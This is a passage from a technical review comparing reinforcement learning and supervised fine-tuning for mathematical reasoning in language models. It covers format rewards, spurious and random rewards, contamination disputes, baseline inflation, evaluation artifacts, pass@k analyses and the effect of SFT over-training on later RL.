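One problem about a sail cannot contain much new mathematics, so the researchers tested what else the model was learning. They replaced the correctness reward with one that gave 1 whenever the verifier could parse an answer, right or wrong. The table shows results for the set of 1,209 problems, with the share of responses containing a boxed answer in brackets. AMC, like AIME, is an American school competition, and Minerva Math consists of undergraduate science problems. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

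| Test (%) | Before RL | Reward for any parseable answer | Reward for a correct answer | Format share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0 (60) | 65.0 (94) | 73.6 (100) | 77% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1 (83) | 45.9 (94) | 50.6 (100) | 79% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1 (59) | 17.6 (89) | 32.4 (99) | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 (75) | 8.3 (83) | 17.1 (99) | 15% |
| Average of six tests | 17.6 (72) | 28.7 (91) | 35.9 (99) | 61% |

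On the most popular benchmark, a reward that ignores correctness produces about three quarters of the gain. The share is far lower on Minerva Math and AIME 2024, although the AIME figures are noisy because the test has only 30 problems.

Dividing accuracy by the share of boxed responses gives a rough value for the second factor in the identity. On MATH-500, this value is 60% before training, 69% after training with the format reward, and 74% after training with the correctness reward. On Minerva Math, the corresponding values are 14%, 20%, and 33%. The correctness reward therefore improved the answers as well as their format, most clearly on Minerva Math, the harder benchmark.

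Much of the "format correction" in this experiment consisted of learning to finish a response, which "packaging" doesn't quite describe. Wang, Yang and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, look for a correct answer anywhere in the response, boxed or not. It found one in 35.8% of the untrained model's responses, almost the same as the 36.0% that the ordinary scoring program gave. The untrained model was therefore not leaving right answers outside the box, but often gave no answer at all. Up to about 40% of its MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, and when asked for the roots of a cubic equation, it wrote "Highlight" again and again until it stopped. A user would count learning to finish as a real improvement, though hardly as better reasoning.

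Models without this fault gained much less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct repeated itself in only about 2% of responses, and training on all 1,209 problems raised its MATH-500 score by 2.4 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the developers' instruction-tuned version of the base model, started at 73.4%, almost exactly the score the base model reached after RL. Training raised its score by 2.2 points, to 75.6%.

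As a control that needs no training, Wang, Yang and colleagues put the sail problem in the prompt as a worked example, with a solution the model had written. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after RL on the same problem. Averaged over six tests, the prompt recovered 15.0 of the 17.8 points gained by RL. The prompt helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model less, bringing it to 59.0% on MATH-500.

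Format doesn't explain all of the gain in the one-example runs. By step 60 the model boxed its answer in 97% of MATH-500 responses and scored 69.8%. By step 1,860 it scored 74.0%, though it boxed its answers no more often. The gain also depends on the content of the training problem. When the researchers cut the sail problem down to its last step, "Calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$", MATH-500 accuracy reached only 65.4%, practically the same as with the format reward. The full problem first requires the model to set up a relation and solve for a constant, and the additional 7 points seem to come from those steps.

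*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) used the observation to train models on problems without known answers. The method rewards responses for their length and for following the conventions of a written mathematical solution. Its rationale, which fits the table above, is that proper format is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer, and that learning it matters most early in training.

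### Rewards with no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that even a useless reward can change a model's performance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five rewards, starting from a MATH-500 accuracy of 49.4%.

| Response earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| it matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| it matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
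| it matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a non-empty box | 13.8 |

The reward for boxing answers ranked last, so the other rewards probably did not work mainly by teaching the model to box its answers.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to a habit they call code reasoning. In 65% of its MATH-500 responses, the untrained model wrote Python and then made up the program's output, since it had nothing to run the code on. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training with any reward in the table made code more common. The share of responses with code quickly rose to 90% or more for every reward except the coin flip, which took longer to reach a similar level. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without training. The same opening lowered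 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

In a further test, they gave the box reward only when the response contained no Python, and the gain disappeared. The box reward had mostly made the 7-billion-parameter model use Python more often, which it already knew how to do. So a format reward can raise accuracy without teaching the model a format. In the smaller model, Wang, Yang and colleagues identified repetition as the likely fault. Shao and colleagues also suggest that a spurious reward may bring out other habits, including less repetition.

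Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to the clipping in GRPO's objective. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes should cancel, because GRPO's advantages average zero when the rewards are random. GRPO makes several updates on one batch of rollouts, and it stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set proportion, often a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches that limit at 0.12. A token at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, so its probability can rise all the way to 1, while the matching limit on decreases still keeps it from falling far. Random pushes therefore reinforce whatever the model already does most. When the researchers removed clipping, in three different ways, the gains over 650 steps depended on the random seed.

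*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this account and attributes the gains to the test problems having been in Qwen's pretraining data (contamination). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model can have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) addresses the objection that a model which had memorised the answers should have scored well from the start. It concludes from an analysis of the model's layers that training on spurious rewards causes Qwen to start recalling answers it had stored but did not use.

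Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident in its usual outputs, but found that this confidence alone does not raise accuracy. They model how spurious rewards can help even without contamination, and point out that contamination has been found only in Qwen's test problems, not in the problems used for RL. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) describes the dispute but leaves it open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. It does draw the practical lesson, on which the studies agree, that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

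*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found the effect in an OLMo-2 checkpoint. It had seemed specific to Qwen, because in Shao and colleagues' experiments random and wrong rewards left OLMo2 about where it was and often made Llama worse. In the newer experiment, each training prompt was the instruction "Solve the math problem" followed by random tokens in place of a question, and the rewards were decided by coin toss. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps. Training on the random tokens without the instruction had a sharply different outcome. With no question and no meaningful reward, the model cannot have learned any mathematics from this training. It can only have become readier to use what it had learned in pretraining. A second checkpoint changed less when trained on the same rollouts and rewards, so the size of the effect depends on the checkpoint.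 That may be why Shao and colleagues saw so little in their OLMo2 model.

### How low was the starting point?

A reported gain from RL is also overstated if the model's starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example study, with those from official releases and a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were too low. In several, the model scored worse after RL than the original model did when measured properly.

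Chandak and colleagues use a baseline of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Shao and colleagues used 49.4%. Against the higher baseline, the coin-flip model's 70.8% is a gain of 6.5 points and the correctly rewarded model's 78.5% is a gain of 14.2, while the box reward produces no gain. This comparison may understate the gains, since better sampling settings and answer parsing might have raised the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues could not test this because they did not have the trained weights.

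Shao and colleagues' own results partly support the criticism. They report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that irrelevant LaTeX placeholder text can raise its score considerably. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that one such prompt added 19.4 points on MATH-500. This brought the untrained model to 68.8%, close to the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues got from the bare question and 2 points below the score with random rewards. On this model and test, changing the default prompt seems to be enough to reach about 70%, even without RL.

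### Gains that depend on correct answers

Correct rewards took the same model to 78.5%, only about 3 points above the 75.4% it reached with the worked sail problem in its prompt. Their advantage is clearer on problems the model cannot have memorised. Shao and colleagues also tested on AIME 2025, which postdates the training data of every model they used. Correct rewards did clearly better there than all the others, whose effects ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports a similar pattern on generated arithmetic problems.

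The gain from correct labels also does not depend on code reasoning. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, correct labels still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the box reward no longer did. Without this restriction, the share of responses with code under correct labels first jumped, as it did under the other rewards, then declined while the model got better at solving problems in words. OLMo2 gained little from the spurious rewards in these experiments but improved substantially with correct labels.

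All of these are short runs on small models, and Shao and colleagues conclude only that RL at that scale brings out abilities already present. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by contrast, trained for 10,400 steps, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If format alone explained that rise, the verifier must have been able to read at most 20% of the base model's responses, and at least 78% of those must have been correct. It would be extraordinary for a base model to solve AIME problems at that rate whenever it gave a readable answer.

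Readable answers may still account for part of the rise. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped. A response that is cut off before its answer fails, just like one with the answer in the wrong place, so some of the jump may have come from solutions that the model now had room to finish.

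## Whether supervised fine-tuning can improve reasoning as much as reinforcement learning

Even if RL made DeepSeek-R1-Zero better at reasoning, SFT might have done as well with comparable data. Studies that compare the two methods rarely provide it. A model trained with GRPO may learn from eight or sixteen responses to each problem, while the SFT model it is compared with typically learns from one. "Format" in this section again means answer format, because some of these comparisons depend on whether the scoring program could read the answers.

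### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems from DAPO, a public RL dataset. They trained one copy with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem, and others with SFT, in a single pass over correct solutions to the same problems. These solutions came from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the GRPO-trained copy. They tested every copy on five mathematics tests and on twelve tests of other subjects, such as science, planning and everyday physics.

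With one solution per problem, SFT matched RL on mathematics. The average score on the five mathematics tests was 42.7 before training, 50.9 after RL, 50.3 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions and 51.3 after SFT on the RL model's solutions. But RL scored much higher than SFT on the other twelve tests.

Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT datasets. They first matched the number of correct rollouts the model had produced during RL (39,623), which brought SFT's general score to slightly below RL's. They then added 98,641 solutions with wrong final answers to match the total number of rollouts.

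| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Solutions or rollouts | Average of twelve general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on 90% RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

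Wrong solutions helped even though SFT makes every response it trains on more likely, perhaps because most of their steps were sound. Hou and colleagues had two other models grade samples of the wrong solutions, and the graders judged the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones left the general score almost unchanged, at 43.4. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes a similar result, in which chains of thought that a model had paraphrased beat manually constructed ones even when the paraphrased ones contained errors.

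The 90/10 mixture's 0.6-point lead over RL is too small to show that the mixture is better, because each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5. SFT matched RL on both models, which is enough to contradict the view that SFT cannot generalise.

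However, SFT needed RL to close the gap. Training on Qwen3-14B's solutions alone brought the model only to 36.7, even at full scale, and the data that closed the gap came mostly from the RL-trained copy. The puzzle experiments by Lin and colleagues also depended on RL, since their chains of thought came from a model trained with it.

### A score below guessing

The general averages also include some implausible scores. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. Hou and colleagues report 9.2% for the base model, 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem. On MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the test, the same three models scored 21.0%, 31.8% and 0.8%.

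Random guessing would score far higher than the fine-tuned model's 1.1% if the program could extract the answers. The program therefore probably failed to find an answer in most of the model's responses. It would have found one in about 11% of them if those answers were random guesses, and in about 2% if they were as accurate as the RL model's. The base model's score also looks too low. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the same model at 34.8% in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*.

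Hou and colleagues do not explain these scores in their appendix, but they give two details that suggest a cause. Their RL prompts asked for the final answer in a box, while the tests used the default chat template of a standard evaluation package. That package's MMLU-Pro task normally looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, so a model that had learned to box every answer would get no credit for a correct `\boxed{C}`. The published scores fit this explanation, but they also fit a model that had learned to write such long chains of thought that it ran out of room before answering.

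Leaving out the two suspect tests changes the comparison considerably.

| Training, one solution per problem for SFT | All twelve tests | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on 70% RL model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |

The gap between RL and SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions shrinks from 9 points to 3, and the 70/30 mixture nearly matches RL without extra data. So SFT probably seemed to generalise poorly in large part because the model failed to give readable answers, and the larger datasets may have helped partly by making its answers more readable.

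The same doubt applies to RL's gain. About four fifths of its improvement over the base model comes from three tests: MMLU-Pro, ACPBench (a planning test), and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult tasks on which the base model scored only 10.9%). On five of the other nine tests, RL changed the score by a point or less.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to its wider coverage of rare methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods used in each solution, then merged duplicates, which left 138 methods, such as the pigeonhole principle, generating functions and parity arguments. A few are very common, but most are rare. One solution per problem from the RL model covered 101 methods, and eight solutions per problem covered 132. Models trained on the larger datasets used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, and solved more questions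 with them.

To test whether the rare methods caused the improvement, the researchers built a training set only from solutions that used the common ones. On MMLU-Pro, the resulting model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them correctly, while a model trained on unfiltered solutions used them 550 times, 108 of them correctly. The drop in total uses is good evidence that the training data affect which methods a model tries. The drop in correct uses is harder to interpret, because MMLU-Pro is one of the two tests with the unreadable answers, and a change in readability would also change the number of correct uses.

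They support this account with a proof about a simple transformer with one attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each reached by a different method. In the SFT data, one method is common and the rest are rare. SFT mostly strengthens the common one, because the size of each update depends on how often a method appears. RL rewards any correct answer, and in this model it eventually gives all $K$ the same probability. Each test question can be solved by only one method. The RL model almost always solves these questions. The SFT model does too if that method made up at least $1/\log K$ of its training answers, but it is right at most half the time if the share was $1/K$ or less. With 100 methods, those thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

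The even spread under RL depends on the transformer in the proof starting out equally likely to use each method. A pretrained model already uses some methods more often than others, and RL rewards whichever correct method it samples, so RL may reinforce the correct methods the model already uses most instead of spreading its use evenly.

### Training for long enough

Ren and colleagues found another reason why SFT can look worse than it is. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought written by Qwen3-32B, using a program to check that the answers were correct. After one pass over the data, the model had improved greatly at mathematics but little elsewhere, which agrees with an earlier study by Huan and colleagues. The result was different after eight passes. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists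 of programming problems.

| | Before SFT | Step 20 | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 14.7 | 25.7 | 66.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (%) | 41.8 | 28.3 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 37.5 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (%) | 61.8 | 37.8 | 74.4 |
| Average MMLU-Pro response (tokens) | 851 | 27,200 | 4,100 |

The last row suggests a reason for the dip at step 20. Responses averaged 27,200 tokens and the limit was 32,768, so most must have reached the limit or come close. Much of the dip is therefore probably due to answers that the model never finished. Ren and colleagues see response length as a sign of how far learning has got. In their view, the model first copies the length of the examples, and only later learns to use the extra steps to reach an answer.

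Hou and colleagues may have measured some of their SFT models during such a dip. They trained for one pass at a learning rate of 0.00001, and when Ren and colleagues did the same, their model still averaged 23,000 tokens per MMLU-Pro response at the end of training. Undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training on about nine times as many Qwen3-14B solutions raised the general score in Hou and colleagues' experiment by less than 2 points.

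The two teams got different results when they repeated training data. Hou and colleagues found that several passes over a smaller dataset gave worse general scores than one pass over a larger one with a similar amount of training. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over 2,500 examples with one pass over 20,000, using the same number of updates and the same batch size. The model trained on repeated examples scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, and the other scored 46.8%. A model may need several passes to learn from long chains of thought written by a different model, but neither team tested that explanation.

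The kind of solution the model imitates also matters. Ren and colleagues ran SFT on the same mathematics problems with human-written solutions, which were short and of uneven quality, and the LiveCodeBench score fell to 20.4%. When they instead used Qwen3-32B's final write-ups, without the exploratory reasoning before them, the score rose slightly from its level before SFT, to 40.3%, but the AIME 2024 score reached only 17.0%.

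A more surprising result came from a dataset containing only Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT on chains of thought for this game raised the model's scores to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond. The game contains no science and hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model must have learned something more general from it. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned to try an approach, check it and backtrack when it fails. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT teaches only format, unless "format" is defined broadly enough to include a way of solving problems.

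Weaker models did not benefit. A version with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the same long mathematics solutions, fell from 5.7% to 5.0% on AIME 2024 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Its GPQA-Diamond responses still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training, so it had copied the length of the reasoning without improving its scores.

Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems, for the same number of updates. The better of two GRPO runs reached 19.7% on AIME 2024 and 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond, far below SFT on both benchmarks. The researchers warn against treating this as a general ranking, because they did not match total computation and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. SFT on the long solutions also weakened the model's safety, raising the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 20.0% to 53.7%.

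### Learning from a model that has already been through RL

The GRPO model in that comparison had to find good solutions itself, while the SFT model got them from Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-AI made a similar comparison for *DeepSeek-R1*, using a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL, and 72.6% when it was instead trained with SFT on responses from DeepSeek-R1. For a developer with a small model and access to a strong one, distillation is therefore likely to improve reasoning more than RL does, with much less compute.

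However, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had both acquired much of their reasoning through RL. These experiments show that SFT can transfer reasoning to a small model at least as effectively as RL can develop it there, but not that SFT can produce the reasoning in the first place. The closest test of that was training on human-written solutions, which gave poor results, though better human solutions might have worked well.

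### Does RL add abilities or make them likelier?

If RL is the original source of the reasoning, it matters whether RL creates new abilities or only brings out those the model gained in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the pass@k of base and RL-trained models at large $k$. A base model that finds a solution 1% of the time has a 72% chance of finding it at least once in 128 attempts. A large $k$ also removes most of the penalty for poor formatting. If only 10% of a model's responses are readable, 128 attempts still produce about 13 readable ones.

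In Yue and colleagues' experiments, RL models scored higher than their base models at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version at $k=128$. The pattern held across several model families and in programming and visual reasoning as well as mathematics. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more likely to follow reasoning paths it could already take, but also makes it lose some others. Distillation, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

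A model with 128 attempts may reach the right number by luck rather than sound reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had valid chains for 5 of 6 problems, and the RL model for 4 of 6. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

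Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 solutions per problem from public models at three sizes, grouped solutions with similar text, and counted the correct and incorrect groups. RL sharply reduced the number of incorrect groups but also removed some correct ones. SFT on a strong model's reasoning added correct groups and left the incorrect ones in place. The RL result would explain why RL raises pass@1 while the base model scores higher at large $k$. It also suggests that RL in practice narrows the range of correct solutions, unlike the even spread in Hou and colleagues' proof.

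They found the same contrast in individual steps. They grouped sentences into 2,000 clusters by meaning and ranked the clusters by how often each model used them. After RL, usage fell about 2.5 times as steeply from common clusters to rare ones, while after SFT it fell only about a third as steeply. An RL model therefore relies more heavily on a few kinds of step than a distilled model, which spreads its reasoning over many.

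These comparisons use checkpoints that different teams trained on different data, so they cannot isolate the effect of the training method. The similarity measure compares strings of characters, so it may count two wordings of one argument as two paths. Still, the results point in the same direction as those of Yue and colleagues.

Several replies dispute the conclusion that RL cannot go beyond the base model, and Hou and colleagues summarise three of them. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the intermediate reasoning were correct, and by that measure RL did extend what the base model could do. *ProRL* reports that much longer RL training uncovered strategies that the base model could not reach. Sun and colleagues found that RL-trained models could solve tasks that required new combinations of learned skills, but remained weak on tasks that needed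 a fundamentally different approach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) also argues that RL can go beyond the base model, in this case by using a curriculum, or planned order of training problems.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts even an untrained one would eventually write a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand. If a base model would solve a problem once in a billion attempts and RL raises its chance to one in two, then RL has added an ability by their test. RL could do this in stages, by first rewarding solutions to easier problems that share some of the steps, which is why the length of training and the choice of problems are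 central to the replies.

Yue and colleagues were writing about the RL methods of early 2025, and they proposed longer training and multi-turn interaction as ways past the limit. They give good evidence that short RL runs on small models mostly make existing solutions more likely. The later work makes it doubtful that RL in general has this limit.

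## Whether supervised fine-tuning limits later reinforcement learning

If RL mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely, the result depends on which solutions the model can still produce when RL begins. Too much SFT, which usually comes just before RL, can leave the model with very few solutions. Most of the checkpoints below have already learned the answer format, so unreadable answers are rarely the problem here.

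### How a narrow start weakens the signal

SFT that repeats a small or uniform set of examples concentrates probability on the responses in that set. When GRPO then samples a group of rollouts, they are often nearly identical and tend to succeed or fail together, and the model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all get the same reward.

Suppose two SFT checkpoints both have a pass@1 of 25% on the same 100 problems. The moderately trained one solves each problem in 25% of attempts. The over-trained one solves each of 25 problems in 95% of attempts and each of the other 75 in one of every 60 attempts.

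| | Moderately trained | Over-trained |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 25% | 25% |
| best@8 | 90% | 34% |
| best@64 | 100% | 74% |
| Groups of 8 with both successes and failures | 90% | 18% |

GRPO can learn from five times as many groups with the first checkpoint, and pass@1 gives no hint of the difference.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced a similar pair of checkpoints in *When RL Fails after SFT* by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2 passes over the data and for 32. Pass@1 on MATH-500 was 15.2% after 2 passes and 15.8% after 32. Pass@k was 15.3 points higher than pass@1 after 2 passes but only 11.2 points higher after 32, and entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024. RL then improved the 32-pass checkpoint much less than the 2-pass one.

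Uniform groups probably explain only part of why over-training hinders RL. Liu and colleagues found that the over-trained checkpoint had larger gradients during RL than the moderately trained one, yet its parameters moved less. If over-training merely removed the signal, the gradients should have been small. The researchers think that small parameter changes have abrupt effects in an over-trained model, which makes it hard to optimise. They repaired the model by averaging its parameters with those of the base model and resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfident predictions, after which RL worked again.

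Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, derive how the signal depends on the success rate. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the expected variance of the rewards in a group of $g$ rollouts is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

which shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. With groups of eight, more than half of all groups contain no success once $p$ falls below 8.3%.

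They tested this by running GRPO from five SFT checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model, with three random seeds per checkpoint. All figures in the table are percentages on 40 programming problems.

| Passes over the SFT data | pass@1 before RL | pass@10 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1 | 66.3 | 80.6 | 59.7 |
| 1.9 | 16.3 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 64.3 |
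| 2.9 | 15.9 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 59.4 |
| 3.8 | 17.3 | 67.5 | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| 5.8 | 18.7 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 55.3 |

The checkpoint with the best pass@1 before RL had the lowest peak. Aphale and Liu emphasise the 32.5-point gap in peaks, but the gap is only 4.4 points in the last column, for which they drew 128 samples per problem instead of 20. The two columns can't be compared directly, because the most heavily trained checkpoint scores higher after RL than at its supposed peak. The last column also shows that RL lowered pass@10 from every starting point. So the experiment is decent evidence that longer SFT made a worse starting point for RL, but weak evidence of how much worse.

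By contrast, all four DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B checkpoints improved slightly with RL. Their pass@1 before RL was between 35% and 41%, far above the 8.3% threshold. Over-training may therefore do the most harm to models that rarely succeed before RL.

### Better before RL, worse after it

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether a better SFT score leads to a better final model. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. In one set of experiments, they drew the SFT examples from a single source and varied the number of examples, the number of passes and the learning rate. In the other, they kept the training procedure fixed and varied the examples, choosing the shortest, the longest or a random selection. They then gave every checkpoint within a model family the same GRPO training, with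 16 rollouts per problem. They measured performance as pass@1 averaged over seven mathematics tests.

They found counter-examples in all three model families:

- The SFT score of Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct kept rising for up to four passes over the data, but its score after RL stopped rising after two.
- SFT raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base well above its starting level, but the more passes it had, the lower it scored after RL.
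- Llama3-8B-Instruct improved faster when it trained on the shortest examples than on random ones, but ended up lower after RL.

Kang and colleagues suggest that short examples are easy to learn but teach the model little about reasoning, because they resemble what it already writes. On MATH-500, Llama trained with SFT on varied, unrepeated examples scored about 5 points lower than a copy trained on repeated ones, but about 6 points higher after both had gone through RL.

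Whether SFT helped or hurt Qwen3 depended on the choice of examples. Several kinds of SFT led to a worse final model than RL on the base model alone, but Qwen3's best final score in the study came after SFT on a mixture of 10,000 of the longest examples and 10,000 of the shortest.

Held-out loss and pass@64, both measured before RL, predicted the final ranking better than pass@1 did. Held-out loss is the SFT loss on examples kept out of training. It starts to rise when a model overfits, even if the model's accuracy is still improving. The table gives rank correlations with the score after RL, where 1 means the rankings match exactly.

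| What varied | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of SFT, Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of SFT, Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples, Llama | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples, Mistral | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The lower rows have no entry for held-out loss because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Even pass@1 has a correlation of about 0.7 or more, so a better SFT score is usually a good sign, but not a dependable one. The table omits Qwen3 because Kang and colleagues used it only as an illustration, although its SFT scores were the most misleading of the three.

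Pass@64 is not always a reliable predictor either. In the experiment by Aphale and Liu, it stayed between 89.7% and 93.2% before RL for all five Qwen checkpoints, so it was little help in identifying the weaker ones. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints trained with different versions of the SFT loss and found that pass@k at large $k$ did not always preserve their ranking. The version that gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base its best score before RL gave it the worst score afterwards.

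### A window for starting RL

In the card game, accuracy under a changed rule peaked at SFT checkpoint 140 and then fell. Jin and colleagues started RL from checkpoints throughout SFT, up to checkpoint 1,600. RL restored some of the lost accuracy, but only when it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. In that range, the model solved roughly 40 to 80% of games under the training rule, so its rewards reflected a mix of successes and failures. Outside that range, the model mostly succeeded or mostly failed.

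According to Jin and colleagues, RL on the training rule helps with a different rule because many hands have several solutions. For example, four sixes make 24 as 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 or 6 × 6 − 6 − 6. If the reference response contains the first formula, SFT lowers the probability of the second, while a verifier rewards both. RL can therefore undo some of the narrowing from SFT.

RL rarely exceeded the early peak, and Jin and colleagues conclude that it restores ability more than it creates it. But the peak was low, at about 18% of games. A developer would also struggle to stop fine-tuning at that point, because the loss on the training rule keeps falling long afterwards. Finding the peak requires a test on the changed rule, whereas RL recovers some of the ability without one.

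Chu and colleagues had already found that RL could not restore a model's performance under changed rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. The cause may have been that the rewards were nearly all alike. Another possible cause is that the rule stayed the same during RL, as it had during SFT, so training did not push a model that had stopped using the rule to start using it again.

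Jin and colleagues also found a loss and partial recovery when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B with SFT on the Open-R1 reasoning data and then with RL on mathematics problems. The model's average on six tests outside mathematics fell from 55.3 at an early checkpoint to 51.1 at the end of SFT, then rose to 54.6 after RL. But instruction compliance barely improved, as RL recovered only 0.2 of the roughly 9 points lost on IFEval.

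Work on specialised tasks also suggests that RL needs some SFT, but not too much. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to find security flaws in code. GRPO gave the worst results without any SFT, but as the number of SFT passes grew, GRPO helped less and eventually made the model worse. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the mathematics of wireless signals, reports that the last SFT checkpoint was a noticeably worse starting point for RL than an earlier one. It attributes this to the model fitting the formatting and answer patterns of the SFT data too closely. If so, learning a format too thoroughly can hinder later reasoning.

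### Weaker models need more help

The gain from starting with SFT also depends on how strong the model is. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined this in models that reason about images, where earlier studies had reported that SFT hinders RL. They trained four Qwen models with SFT and RL data from the same sources. The table gives the average over four visual mathematics tests. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails.

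| Model (%) | Before training | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO alone | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
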